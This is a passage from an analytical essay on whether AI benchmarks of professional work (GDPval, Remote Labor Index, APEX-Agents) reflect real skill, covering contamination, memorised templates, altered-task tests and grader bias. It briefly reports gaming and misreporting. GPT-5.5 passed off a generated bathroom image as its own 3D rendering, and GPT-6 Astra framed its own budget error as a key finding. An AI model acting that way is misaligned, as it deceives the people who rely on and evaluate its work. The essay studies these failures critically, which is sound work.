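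OpenAI could correct for this by comparing a new model's gap between public and private tasks with the gap for a model it tested before publishing the tasks, such as GPT-5. Suppose the older model wins 40 per cent of the public tasks and 44 per cent of the private ones, while the new model wins 64 and 58 per cent. The new model's 6-point gap is below the 7-point threshold. But the older model did 4 points worse on the public tasks than on the private ones, so the gap has shifted by 10 points in favour of the public tasks.

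Whether that 10-point shift is significant depends on how often the two models succeed on the same tasks. If their results are unrelated, the threshold is about 10.2 points, and the shift falls just short. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, much of the variation between tasks cancels out, which lowers the threshold to about 7.2 points and makes the shift significant.

This correction assumes that difficulty affects both models equally. A new model that is much better at long tasks would improve more on the public set even without having seen it. Comparing several older models with several new ones would help test that explanation. If only one new model showed a large shift, contamination would be a more likely cause than a general improvement on long tasks.

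Matched comparisons can still be inconclusive. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared how well models found the relevant file in leaderboard tasks and in similar public ones. Models did better on the leaderboard tasks in every estimate, but none of the main results was statistically clear. The paper adds that such a gap wouldn't show that training contamination was the cause.

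OpenAI has published expert win rates only for the public tasks, so outsiders can't compare them with win rates on the private tasks. If each verdict takes an expert one hour at $40 an hour, one verdict on each of the 1,320 tasks would cost about $53,000 per model. For its own models, OpenAI would also have to show that its training teams had no access to the private tasks, since it could train on tasks that its competitors can't see.

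### Contamination that affects both sets

Comparing public and private scores can't detect training that raises both by the same amount. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on exact copies of half the murder mysteries raised the score on both halves by more than 20 points. A comparison of public and private scores would have shown a gap of 0.6 points and missed the rise.

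GDPval's public and private sets come from the same process, with the same kinds of experts, instructions and reviews. A model trained on tasks like those in Snorkel AI's *GDPVal+ sample* could learn how to lay out a deliverable and which details graders reward, and this would help it equally on both sets. Some of that improvement would be real skill, but comparing scores on the two sets can't show how much.

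A result showing little effect from training on the public tasks would therefore support only a narrow claim. If OpenAI found that the gap had shifted by only 1 point, with a margin of error of 7, having seen the public tasks probably added no more than about 8 points to the public score. A food company choosing a model could stop worrying that the score came mainly from memorised answers to those 220 tasks. But the company still wouldn't know whether the model checks a supplier's delivery dates because the contract requires it or because every practice memo contained a false on-time figure.

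## Does a good deliverable show skill or a memorised template?

A single good deliverable rarely shows whether a model has skill or a memorised template. A model using a template fills in a learned form for that type of document without working out what the case requires. When the form fits the case, both approaches produce the same memo. Researchers can tell them apart by changing one fact so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In studies of tax and criminal law, models often got such altered cases wrong, but there is much less evidence on memos, spreadsheets and slide decks.

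### Professionals use templates too

The analyst at the food company probably didn't invent the layout of the packaging memo. Lawyers draft contracts from old ones, and auditors fill in standard workpapers. In GDPval, the request often supplies the template. One public task from Patwardhan and colleagues is to write a weekly schedule for property managers, and the request names all four columns of the table. In another, an auditor has to put the change between quarters in column J and mark each sampled row with a "1" in column K. A model that follows a template is therefore doing what the job requires, and the useful evidence of skill comes from cases where the template doesn't fit.

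A model could write the packaging memo from memory, giving "88 per cent" because it has met this task before. It could fill in a template, putting the right figures from the new files under the right headings and ending with the recommendation that such memos usually contain. Or it could use the same headings with judgement, checking whether the usual recommendation suits this contract.

Changing the files would show whether the model had used skill or a memorised template. In one altered version, the spreadsheet shows that 91 per cent of orders arrived on time. In another, the lawyer's email gives 31 May as the last day for notice. If the manager writes on 3 June, the contract in that second version has already renewed, and the company can no longer use the threat of leaving to get a one-year term and a penalty clause.

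| How the model works | Original files | On-time rate is now 91% | Notice deadline is now 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Good memo | Still reports 88% | Still gives 30 June and recommends the one-year renewal |
| Form-filling | Good memo | Reports 91% | Gives the new date, but still recommends the one-year renewal |
| Judgement | Good memo | Reports 91% | Warns that the contract has already renewed and changes the advice |

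Real models will mix these, so a test can only measure how often each happens.

The record of a model's work can also reveal that it recalled an answer instead of working one out. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task that asked for an efficient sorting procedure. The model submitted the best published procedure and received full marks, but the record showed no sign that it had searched for a solution.

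Form-filling can leave contradictions inside a deliverable. *DeliverBench* (2026), a test built from multi-stage professional projects, describes an audit in which the model acknowledged in its summary that nobody had verified whether the list of records was complete, but concluded in the detailed workpaper that it was. In another project, the model recorded a corrected payment in a note and left the old amount in the payment schedule. *DeliverBench* presents these failures as representative but doesn't report how common they are. People leave such contradictions too, usually when they update one part of a file in a hurry.

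### GDPval's two prompt experiments

In one of two relevant experiments on GDPval, OpenAI cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length on average. The short versions left out where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, and Patwardhan and colleagues say it struggled to work out the missing context.

A good GDPval score therefore seems to be partly due to the expert who wrote the request. If the expert asks the model to compare the supplier's on-time figure with the delivery dates, the model doesn't have to come up with the comparison, which was arguably the most skilled part of the analyst's work.

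But the short requests removed help with both form and analysis. A model that had memorised the usual layout should have needed the formatting instructions least, so the drop could even count against the template explanation. Professionals might also do worse with less than half the instructions, but Patwardhan and colleagues report no such comparison. They ran the experiment on an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates can't be compared with the published ones. The experiment would have been more informative if they had made two short versions of each request, one without the layout instructions and one without the hints about analysis.

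In the other experiment, OpenAI gave GPT-5 extra instructions to check its work, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent. GPT-5 looked at images of its finished pages in 97 per cent of cases, up from 15 per cent.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that the instructions encouraged GPT-5 to check for correctness as well as layout. But the five mandatory checks in the lightly edited version they published cover appearance, the instructions in the request, and whether the right files are present and open properly. None requires the model to recalculate a figure. This suggests that graders were marking GPT-5 down for how its work looked, and that it did better without improving its analysis.

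That reading is uncertain because OpenAI changed two other things at the same time. It let the model fetch material from the web, and it had a GPT-5 judge choose the best of four attempts. Choosing the best attempt could by itself account for the gain. If each attempt had an independent 39 per cent chance of winning, a perfect judge would find a winner among the four 86 per cent of the time. A judge that achieved only a tenth of that improvement would add almost 5 points. The instructions also fixed real defects. A purchasing manager would send back a memo full of black squares, and a professional who proofreads does better work than one who doesn't.

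### What happens when researchers alter the task

Altered-task studies became well known through school mathematics. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates and used them to generate versions with different names and numbers. Many models of the time lost accuracy when only the numbers changed. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers have since applied the same method to professional material.

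In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues tested models on a set of tax cases called SARA. They gave each model the tax rules and a case, and asked whether a statement about the case was true. Then they changed numbers in the cases, the rules, or both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions that need arithmetic.

| Model | Original | Case changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
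|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

GPT-5 scored 90 per cent on the questions that need no arithmetic, both before and after Kordjamshidi and colleagues paraphrased the cases. They also tested whether each model could pick out the original wording of a case among close imitations. Gemini 3 Pro did this far more often than GPT-4o, and the researchers conclude that memorised cases had inflated the scores of the stronger models.

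Another possible explanation is that the false statements in the altered cases were wrong by only about 1 to 5 per cent of the tax due, so a model had to calculate almost exactly to reject them. GPT-4o's steady results are also less impressive than they look. When asked to calculate the tax, it was right in only 10 per cent of the original cases, so it can't have reached 80 per cent on the true-or-false questions by careful arithmetic.

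The calculation questions avoid the problem of near misses, and scores fell less on them. When both the case and the rules changed, GPT-5's score fell from 80 to 74 per cent, which could be chance with about 100 cases. GPT-5.1's fell from 82 to 66. Memorisation probably raised some scores, but by less than the drop from 98 to 73 implies.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also had the models translate each case into formal logic and let a separate program apply the rules. GPT-5 then scored 95 per cent on all four versions, so it could read the altered facts, and its difficulty was in working out what followed from them. A model that fills in a form might have the same difficulty with the packaging contract, copying the new deadline correctly but missing that the date had passed.

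The closest match to that situation comes from Chinese criminal law. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of case descriptions covering 261 charges. The two descriptions in a pair share a charge and nearly all their facts but differ in one legally decisive condition, so the facts establish the charge in only one of them. Wang and colleagues tested two small models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and both tended to find the charge established in both descriptions.

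Wang and colleagues then trained each model on the correct verdicts for both halves of about 9,000 pairs. The trained models scored about 99 per cent on new pairs, but only about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on a test drawn from other collections of cases. Half the descriptions in that test lacked the evidence to support the charge, and the models accepted the charge in 94 to 97 per cent of those.

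On the larger of those collections, the 8-billion-parameter model made that error in 63 per cent of cases before training and 96.5 per cent afterwards. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts from the way the pairs were constructed. Models can therefore learn a template for a test built from altered tasks too, once developers train them on enough examples.

These were small models, and the best current ones are much more reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every question in a family correctly four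 times, those five averaged 86 per cent.

Most of that fall can be explained without a memorised template. If each attempt had an independent 97 per cent chance of success, a model would get sixteen in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues found that the originals and the variants were about equally hard. Only 8 per cent of wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise, while 73 per cent came from misreading an image. These shares are approximate because one of the tested models classified the errors.

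The results are good news about the leading models, but the questions took people about a minute each, and the memo took much longer. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict measure. The larger gap matters to an employer that sends a model forty similar contracts, because it needs consistent work.

On longer professional documents, models still make errors that look like form-filling. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a test of questions about real professional files, reports that models quoted sections of a deed that a later amendment had replaced. In a property valuation, every model in the first round took the label "PENDING" as a reason to doubt the sale prices. The label was in the column for registration dates and had no bearing on the estimate. The models seem to have assumed the usual meaning of "pending" without checking what it meant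 in that table. *GDP.pdf* includes only questions that at least two leading models had failed, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary work.

### What graders reward

A model can learn to satisfy a grader's taste in documents without learning to analyse a contract. GDPval's results by file type are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders praised for its appearance, did better than its competitors on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that tasks with plain-text answers tend to come from different occupations, so something other than appearance could explain the pattern.

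The effect of length is harder to assess, because Patwardhan and colleagues break down win rates by sector, occupation, file type and the time a task takes, but not by the length of the deliverable. OpenAI evidently didn't think that more text always helped, since its extra instructions told GPT-5 to avoid verbosity and to keep the message accompanying its files to four sentences.

Automatic graders may be easier to satisfy with form alone. In Su and colleagues' experiment, deleting a worksheet lowered a deliverable's score far more than changing its numbers did. A missing sheet is obvious, while finding a wrong number requires redoing the calculation.

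Rubrics can have the same weakness even when the grader applies them perfectly. If the deadline in the 15-point rubric for the packaging memo were 31 May, a memo dated 3 June that recommended the one-year renewal with a penalty could still get full marks, even though the company could no longer follow its advice. It would earn 3 points for a recommendation with a reason, 4 for the yearly cost, 4 for spotting the supplier's false on-time figure, 3 for stating the 31 May deadline and 1 for its length.

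One remedy is to deduct points for likely mistakes. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* describes Surge AI's rubrics for its document tasks, which include penalties for errors that the request doesn't mention. The packaging rubric could remove all 15 points from a memo that treats the renewal as still open. But the rubric's writer has to foresee the mistake, and a developer who trains on many such penalties may teach the model a list of mistakes to avoid.

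*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test based on professional workbooks, grades only the model's written answer and ignores any files it creates, which removes appearance from the comparison. This separates understanding a spreadsheet from producing one. A test like GDPval can't do this for every task, because layout is part of what makes a slide deck usable. But graders could judge a sample of memos twice, once as submitted and once as plain text in a standard layout. If a model's win rate fell sharply in plain text, much of its advantage would have come from presentation.

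### A test with the packaging memo

To find out whether a model uses judgement on supplier contracts, a tester would need perhaps 100 contract files, each in two versions. In the control version, the usual recommendation is right. The altered version changes one fact so that the recommendation is wrong, and keeps everything else the same, including the request, the number of emails and the layout of the spreadsheet. In the packaging files, the only change is to a date, from 30 June to 31 May. Other files would need different changes, such as a minimum-order clause the company can't meet or a supplier whose on-time figure is accurate, because otherwise a model could pass by looking for expired deadlines.

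The control is essential because a model could pass the altered cases by objecting to everything. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in more than 7,500 contracts. In one large group, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected about 92 per cent of the flawed contracts, but its overall accuracy was about 48 per cent. Together with its precision, those figures imply that it also flagged roughly 95 per cent of the sound ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now old and small, but newer models may have practised on tasks that always contain a trap.

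The tester should therefore count a pair as correct only if the model gets both the control and the altered file right. A model that always gives the usual recommendation gets every control right and every altered file wrong, so it scores 50 per cent on individual files but zero on pairs. A model that always departs from the usual recommendation gets the same scores if graders check only whether it departs.

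Suppose b is the number of pairs in which the model handles only the control correctly, and c is the number in which it handles only the altered version correctly. A standard test for paired results is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z value above about 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance. If a model fails only the altered version in 20 pairs and only the control in 5, z is 15 divided by 5, or 3, which is strong evidence that the altered fact made the model fail more often. With 10 and 4, z is 1.6, so the tester would need more files.

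Even a clear difference might mean only that altered contracts are harder. Missed deadlines are unusual, and a purchasing professional could overlook one too. The tester should give both versions to professionals, with no one seeing both halves of a pair, and subtract their drop from the model's:

Template effect = (model's control score − model's altered score) − (professionals' control score − professionals' altered score)

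If the model's score falls from 90 to 60 per cent and the professionals' score falls from 92 to 84, only 22 points of the model's 30-point drop can be attributed to a template, because the professionals also dropped 8 points.

The model should also attempt each version several times. If it has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each memo right, it has only a 66 per cent chance of getting all eight right in four attempts at each version. Requiring every attempt to pass could therefore make a model that occasionally errs look like one that fills in a memorised template, so the tester should compare the failure rates on the two versions.

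Someone has to check the altered files before the test. *VADE* (2026) describes a way of producing financial tasks from professional sources. In its comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 tasks directly from source documents, and 16 had reference answers with defects that would have affected scores. *VADE*'s own process produced 4 such tasks out of 50. A changed date can also contradict an attachment that nobody updated. Two purchasing experts should solve each altered file without seeing the intended answer, and the tester should drop any file on which they disagree.

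A harder version would change the fact after the model has started. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) does this in its office tasks. In one, the model turns meeting notes into a task list and learns while reading them that a deadline is in ten days, not two weeks. The lawyer could similarly correct the notice date after the model has opened the first email. The grader would then check that the summary, the table and the recommendation all reflect the new date, since a model filling in a template might update only one of them.

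### The case that the gains are real

Many people who train models on work samples would object that this question is too suspicious. A junior analyst learns to write supplier memos by imitating old ones and having a manager correct the results. After a hundred memos, the analyst has a template and also knows when not to use it. On this view, if a model improves in the same way, its higher score reflects successful training.

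There is good evidence for this view. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* describes training an open model, Kimi-K2.7, on 1,465 expert-written document tasks. The model's average rubric score on GDPval's public tasks rose from 0.571 to 0.746. In the four GDPval sectors with no counterpart in the training material, the share of tasks earning at least 90 per cent of the points rose from 20.0 to 33.7 per cent after two of the three training rounds. The model also began to check what its files contained, where before it had checked only that they existed.

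Su and colleagues likewise found gains in occupations missing from their training set. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that training on 363 long tasks with many tools improved a model's results on SWE-bench Pro, though none of the tasks involved software engineering. A memorised template for supplier memos wouldn't help a model repair code. The paper attributes the gain to better habits, such as keeping to a goal and verifying results, but says controlled comparisons are needed to prove the cause.

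Overlap between the training data and the test doesn't easily explain such gains either. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that 27 tasks in one test shared 13-word sequences with the training data, but the shared text was stock strings such as field names and timestamps. The trained model still gained 11.0 points on the remaining tasks.

The size of a gain can still mislead. In the Kimi-K2.7 study, the number of GDPval tasks that earned no credit fell from 54 to 10 out of 220. The average score on tasks that earned some credit rose from about 0.76 to 0.81 in the second round, then ended at 0.78. If that average had stayed at 0.76, the fall in zero-credit tasks would still have raised the overall score to about 0.72. Most of the final improvement therefore came from producing something a grader could credit. An employer would value that, but it is a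 different skill from knowing when a standard recommendation is wrong.

How much it matters whether a model used judgement or a memorised template depends on what someone wants to conclude from its score. If the claim is only that the model can do this task, it doesn't matter. A food company that needs a sound memo on an ordinary contract has no reason to care which the model used, as long as a person confirms that the contract is ordinary.

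Memorised templates do most harm to the claim that the model can do tasks of this kind, and ordinary tests are poorly suited to detecting them. Suppose the usual recommendation is right for 95 of every 100 supplier contracts. A model that always gives it will score about 95 per cent on a random sample. So will a model that assesses each contract but makes unrelated mistakes in five of every 100. The score is a correct estimate of average success for both models, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Yet the first model fails on every contract where the usual advice is wrong, and those are probably the contracts on which a company most needs advice. To see the difference, a tester has to include far more of these exceptions than occur in practice, and should then report the result separately from the average.

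Training on many real samples may well teach a model to handle those exceptions, if the samples contain enough of them and the graders notice when the model gets them wrong. The gains in unfamiliar sectors make this plausible but don't prove it, because a model can improve in a new occupation and still give the usual advice there.

The comparison with the junior analyst is weakest as support for the claim that the model can do this job. The analyst also sees cases that never became memos, such as when someone noticed that a deadline had passed and called the lawyer. A work sample exists only because somebody decided that a document was needed, so a model trained on thousands of finished memos gets very little practice at deciding that a memo is the wrong response.

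## Do scores on sampled tasks carry over to paid work?

A high score on sampled tasks is good evidence that a model can do similar self-contained work, but much weaker evidence that it can do the rest of a job. Test makers can use only work that people are free to share and that graders know how to judge, and this selection strongly affects scores. In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 per cent on one test of professional work and 21 per cent on another. Differences in the kind of work can explain most of that gap, even without contamination.

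### The work that reaches a test

The packaging memo is a small part of the analyst's week. The analyst also argues with the supplier by phone, enters orders in the company's purchasing software, and reads a colleague's medical note before rearranging the rota. GDPval has no tasks like these because Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that needs personal data, proprietary software, communication between people or extensive tacit knowledge (what experienced workers know but have never written down).

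The exclusions are sensible, since privacy rules out the medical note and a grader can't replay a phone call. But the remaining tasks are ones that somebody can describe in full to a stranger, and describing them may have been much of the job. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make a similar point about tests in general. Designers choose questions that are clearly answerable and have verifiable answers, rather than sampling at random.

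Suppose 40 per cent of the analyst's tasks could go into a test, and a model succeeds at 74 per cent of those. If u is its success rate on the other tasks, its overall success rate is

0.4 × 0.74 + 0.6 × u

The model succeeds at about 30 per cent of the analyst's work if u is zero, and about 90 per cent if u is 1. I think u is probably below 74 per cent, because the excluded tasks often depend on knowledge the model doesn't have, though some are easy, such as copying an order number into the purchasing software.

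Archives of closed companies come disproportionately from young technology firms, but they include half-finished and confidential work because nobody has selected only the tidy documents. If a model scored about the same on tasks from these archives as on tasks written by experts, that would be some evidence that its scores carry over to paid work, because the two samples are biased in different ways.

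### How redaction changes a task

Brand and Burnham (2026) suggest that removing private information from a work sample may also simplify it. Their paper for the research organisation Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compares three tests. The packaging memo shows how removing such information could make a task simpler or more complicated.

Suppose the food company's shared drive holds 200 documents about packaging. The analyst has to check every included file for secrets before sharing the task, so they have a strong reason to include only the orders spreadsheet and the three emails. The model then doesn't have to find the lawyer's email, which may have been the hardest part of the task in the office, or work out which of three spreadsheets is current. It can also guess that the email matters, because nobody would have bothered to redact an irrelevant one.

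Redaction can also remove information the analyst used. The analyst could have used the supplier's name to find a news report that it was closing a factory, or remembered that no other local firm makes the right trays. A model that reads only "the supplier" can do neither. If the analyst blacks out the new price, the model can't calculate the yearly cost and loses 4 of the 15 points in the packaging rubric for a reason unrelated to its ability. Replacing the 4 per cent increase with an invented 9 per cent lets the model do the calculation but may change the right answer, because another supplier might now be cheaper.

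Both effects can occur in the same file, so a test owner can't correct for redaction by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. The food company could measure redaction's effect without showing the files to outsiders. It could have a model write memos on fifty contracts, once from the full drive and once from the redacted folder, and ask its purchasing managers to grade them without knowing which was which.

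### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data supplier Scale AI, uses finished projects instead of new tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, asked freelancers on Upwork to sell them past work they were authorised to share. The freelancers received $41 per project on average. The projects in the final test had originally cost $633 on average, and half had taken more than 11.5 hours.

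The final test has 240 projects, including 33 that the researchers found elsewhere online and used with permission. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. Only ten are public. The team removed personal details or replaced them with synthetic ones, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

RLI has its own selection bias. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and dropped those that involve physical labour or a long wait for results. They also dropped work that graders can't easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The final projects cover 23 categories and lean towards design, video, architecture and other work that people can look at or listen to. Models are very good at programming, so excluding back-end programming probably lowers RLI scores, while GDPval's exclusions probably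 raise its scores.

Three people compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4 per cent of the time in the first round, but two graders who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would agree almost as often.

The best system in that round, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83, a difference of one project.

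Some of that rise comes from giving models more time and better tools. In the first round, models had an hour per project and little relevant software. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second model that criticised drafts until it accepted them. The Center for AI Safety introduced these changes along with the new models, so its results don't separate the effect of the changes from that of the new models.

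### Office tasks and software jobs

APEX-Agents, a test made by Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Experts wrote its 480 tasks from scratch, and a language model helped make them harder. According to Brand and Burnham, each task comes with a simulated workplace containing files and applications, including duplicates and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. This partly restores the clutter that redaction removes, although people had to invent it. About 90 per cent of tasks ask for a written answer, which another model checks against a rubric.

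The table below compares APEX-Agents with GDPval and RLI. The early RLI score comes from Mazeika and colleagues, and the early GDPval score from Patwardhan and colleagues. The February figures come from Brand and Burnham, and the newest from Scale Labs and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Grading | Early top score | Later top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
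| GDPval | New tasks based on experts' jobs | 7 hours | Experts compare with human work | 47.6% (2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly completed freelance projects | 29 hours | Three people compare with human work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 21.3% (October 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | New tasks by bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours | A model checks a rubric | 30% (February 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026) |

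The rise on APEX-Agents is the hardest to interpret. All 480 tasks were public by February, so developers could have trained on them, and Mercor also sells training data. Mercor has since moved to version 1.1 of the test, so changes to the tasks may also explain part of the rise.

SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's 2025 test built from Upwork software jobs, relies less on graders' taste. For coding jobs, automated tests use the repaired program as a user would to check that it works. For management jobs, the model must pick the same freelancer's proposal that the real manager chose. In the first results, the best model completed about a quarter of the public coding jobs.

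The jobs in SWE-Lancer have real prices, but they all come from one company, Expensify, which could share them because it develops its software in public. That openness also makes it easier for the solutions to enter training data. Models now do much better on software tests than they did then. Scale Labs lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer test of long programming tasks, but at 17.9 per cent on RLI.

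### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5 allows the cleanest comparison between GDPval and RLI. In 2025, it scored 39.0 per cent on GDPval and 1.7 per cent on RLI, and both figures appear to include ties. OpenAI tested the model on GDPval before publishing any of the tasks, so practice on them can't explain the 37-point gap.

RLI projects take about four times as long, but length doesn't seem to be the main reason either. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models' success rates on RLI stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. A model may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet finish hours of programming in minutes.

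Differences in grading explain only a little of the gap between RLI and GDPval scores. RLI takes a majority vote, while GDPval averages individual verdicts. If each GDPval verdict had an independent 39 per cent chance of favouring GPT-5, a majority vote of three would lower its score to about 34 per cent. RLI's standard may even be more lenient, because a deliverable slightly worse than the professional's can pass if a client would still accept it, but would lose a GDPval comparison. RLI graders also averaged only 11 minutes per verdict, compared with more than an hour for GDPval, and may have missed some faults.

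Neither GDPval nor RLI lets a model ask the client a question, so interaction can't explain the gap between them. Most paid work does involve interaction with the client, which could help or hurt a model. A client might change the brief halfway through, but could also correct a bad first draft. HiL-Bench, another of Scale Labs' tests, measures whether models detect missing information and ask about it. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 on that test and Muse Wonder 79.7, so current models have some of this skill, but they can't use it in GDPval or RLI.

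The remaining possible causes of GPT-5's gap are the kind of work and the conditions in which models did it. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the models' deliverables and corrupted files in 17.6 per cent. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The early software probably made this worse, but Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 per cent after the first improvements. Weakness at visual work is therefore probably the largest cause of the gap.

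Scores for current models still depend on which tasks a test includes and how it counts successes. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4 per cent of tasks but earns an average score of 71.6 per cent. The two figures differ by 28 points only because they count partly successful work differently.

For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate, which GDPval includes. The best model scores only 12 per cent on GDPx. A reader who knew only that both tests measure "valuable work" would not know why their scores differ so much.

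An automatic grader can also distort the score. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one until it matched human verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's RLI projects, while human graders passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A grader has to open the 3D file in the right program to catch this. APEX-Agents also uses a model as its grader, but checking a fact in a written answer is much easier.

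Contamination is still possible. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5 per cent of GDPval's public tasks require a view of events that are now in the past, such as an energy market analysis for the first half of 2025. A newer model may have been trained on data that shows what happened next. But even if this turned every one of those tasks from a loss into a win, the model's score would rise by only about 5 points.

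The private projects in RLI provide better evidence that models have improved. RLI's published scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so they seem to include the ten public ones. Memorising all ten would add at most 4.2 points, much less than the rise from 2.5 to 21.25 per cent. Better working conditions, which an employer can also provide, could explain more of that rise than memorisation.

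### Tests on an organisation's own work

An organisation that tests models on its own work doesn't have to share or redact anything. Epoch AI did this with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the rubric items. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

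In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employer would have to know the work well to catch the error, and correcting it would require rerunning the experiment.

Epoch's selection lowers the models' scores because it deliberately kept tasks that it can't yet hand over to them. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If charts had remained as a sixth category with full marks, the average would have been about 71 per cent instead of 65.

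In a follow-up that included newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's combined index of test scores. This is direct evidence that a model can top the rankings and still produce work that an employer wouldn't accept. However, it comes from one small research organisation, and a company with more routine work might get better results.

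*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of jobs. It draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and finds that models were improving gradually across many kinds of work. Leaked tasks from one test would not easily explain gains that broad. But the study includes only tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, so it has some of the same selection bias as GDPval.

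Freelance marketplaces show what clients pay for when AI is available. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Clients may be paying more for people who can use AI, so these findings don't show that they would accept a model's work without those people.

### Why slow adoption doesn't show that scores are inflated

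The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent in McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, even though test scores had risen sharply over the previous year. Accurate scores could easily have produced the same survey result, so the result does not show that the scores were inflated.

If tasks like the packaging memo take up 12 hours of the analyst's 40-hour week, and a model makes them 1.12 times as fast, as estimated for GPT-5 on GDPval, the analyst saves about 1.3 hours a week. The food company still pays the same salary, so its profit doesn't change unless the analyst uses that time for something valuable. Better models should save more time, but Brand and Burnham expect checking to take up a growing share of people's time even if models master the tests.

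Epoch's results suggest another reason. If a model's work improves from meeting 30 per cent of an employer's requirements to meeting 65 per cent, its score more than doubles, but the employer may still have to redo the work and so save no money.

The survey figure also misses some changes, because it counts companies that report any effect. A company whose gain grew from 1 per cent of profit to 5 per cent counts once in both years. Competition may also force companies to pass savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives US consumers $172 billion of value a year beyond what they pay for it. People have taken up AI faster than companies have profited from it. According to the same report, about 53 per cent of the population adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the personal computer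 or the internet.

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers also took years or decades to spread through the economy, because organisations had to change their rules, habits and procedures. The food company might need to decide who is responsible for a memo that a model wrote, and give the model access to the orders spreadsheet, before the company saved any time.

The survey's flat 37 per cent is also consistent with inflated scores, so it can't settle the question. A company could learn more by assigning incoming contracts at random to two models with different test scores. Its managers would record whether they accepted each memo and how long they spent checking and correcting it, without knowing which model had written it. The company would need about 385 contracts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates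 of 50 and 60 per cent. Few food companies review that many, but a large retailer might, or several smaller companies could pool their results.

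## Which ways of sourcing and guarding tasks keep a test valid?

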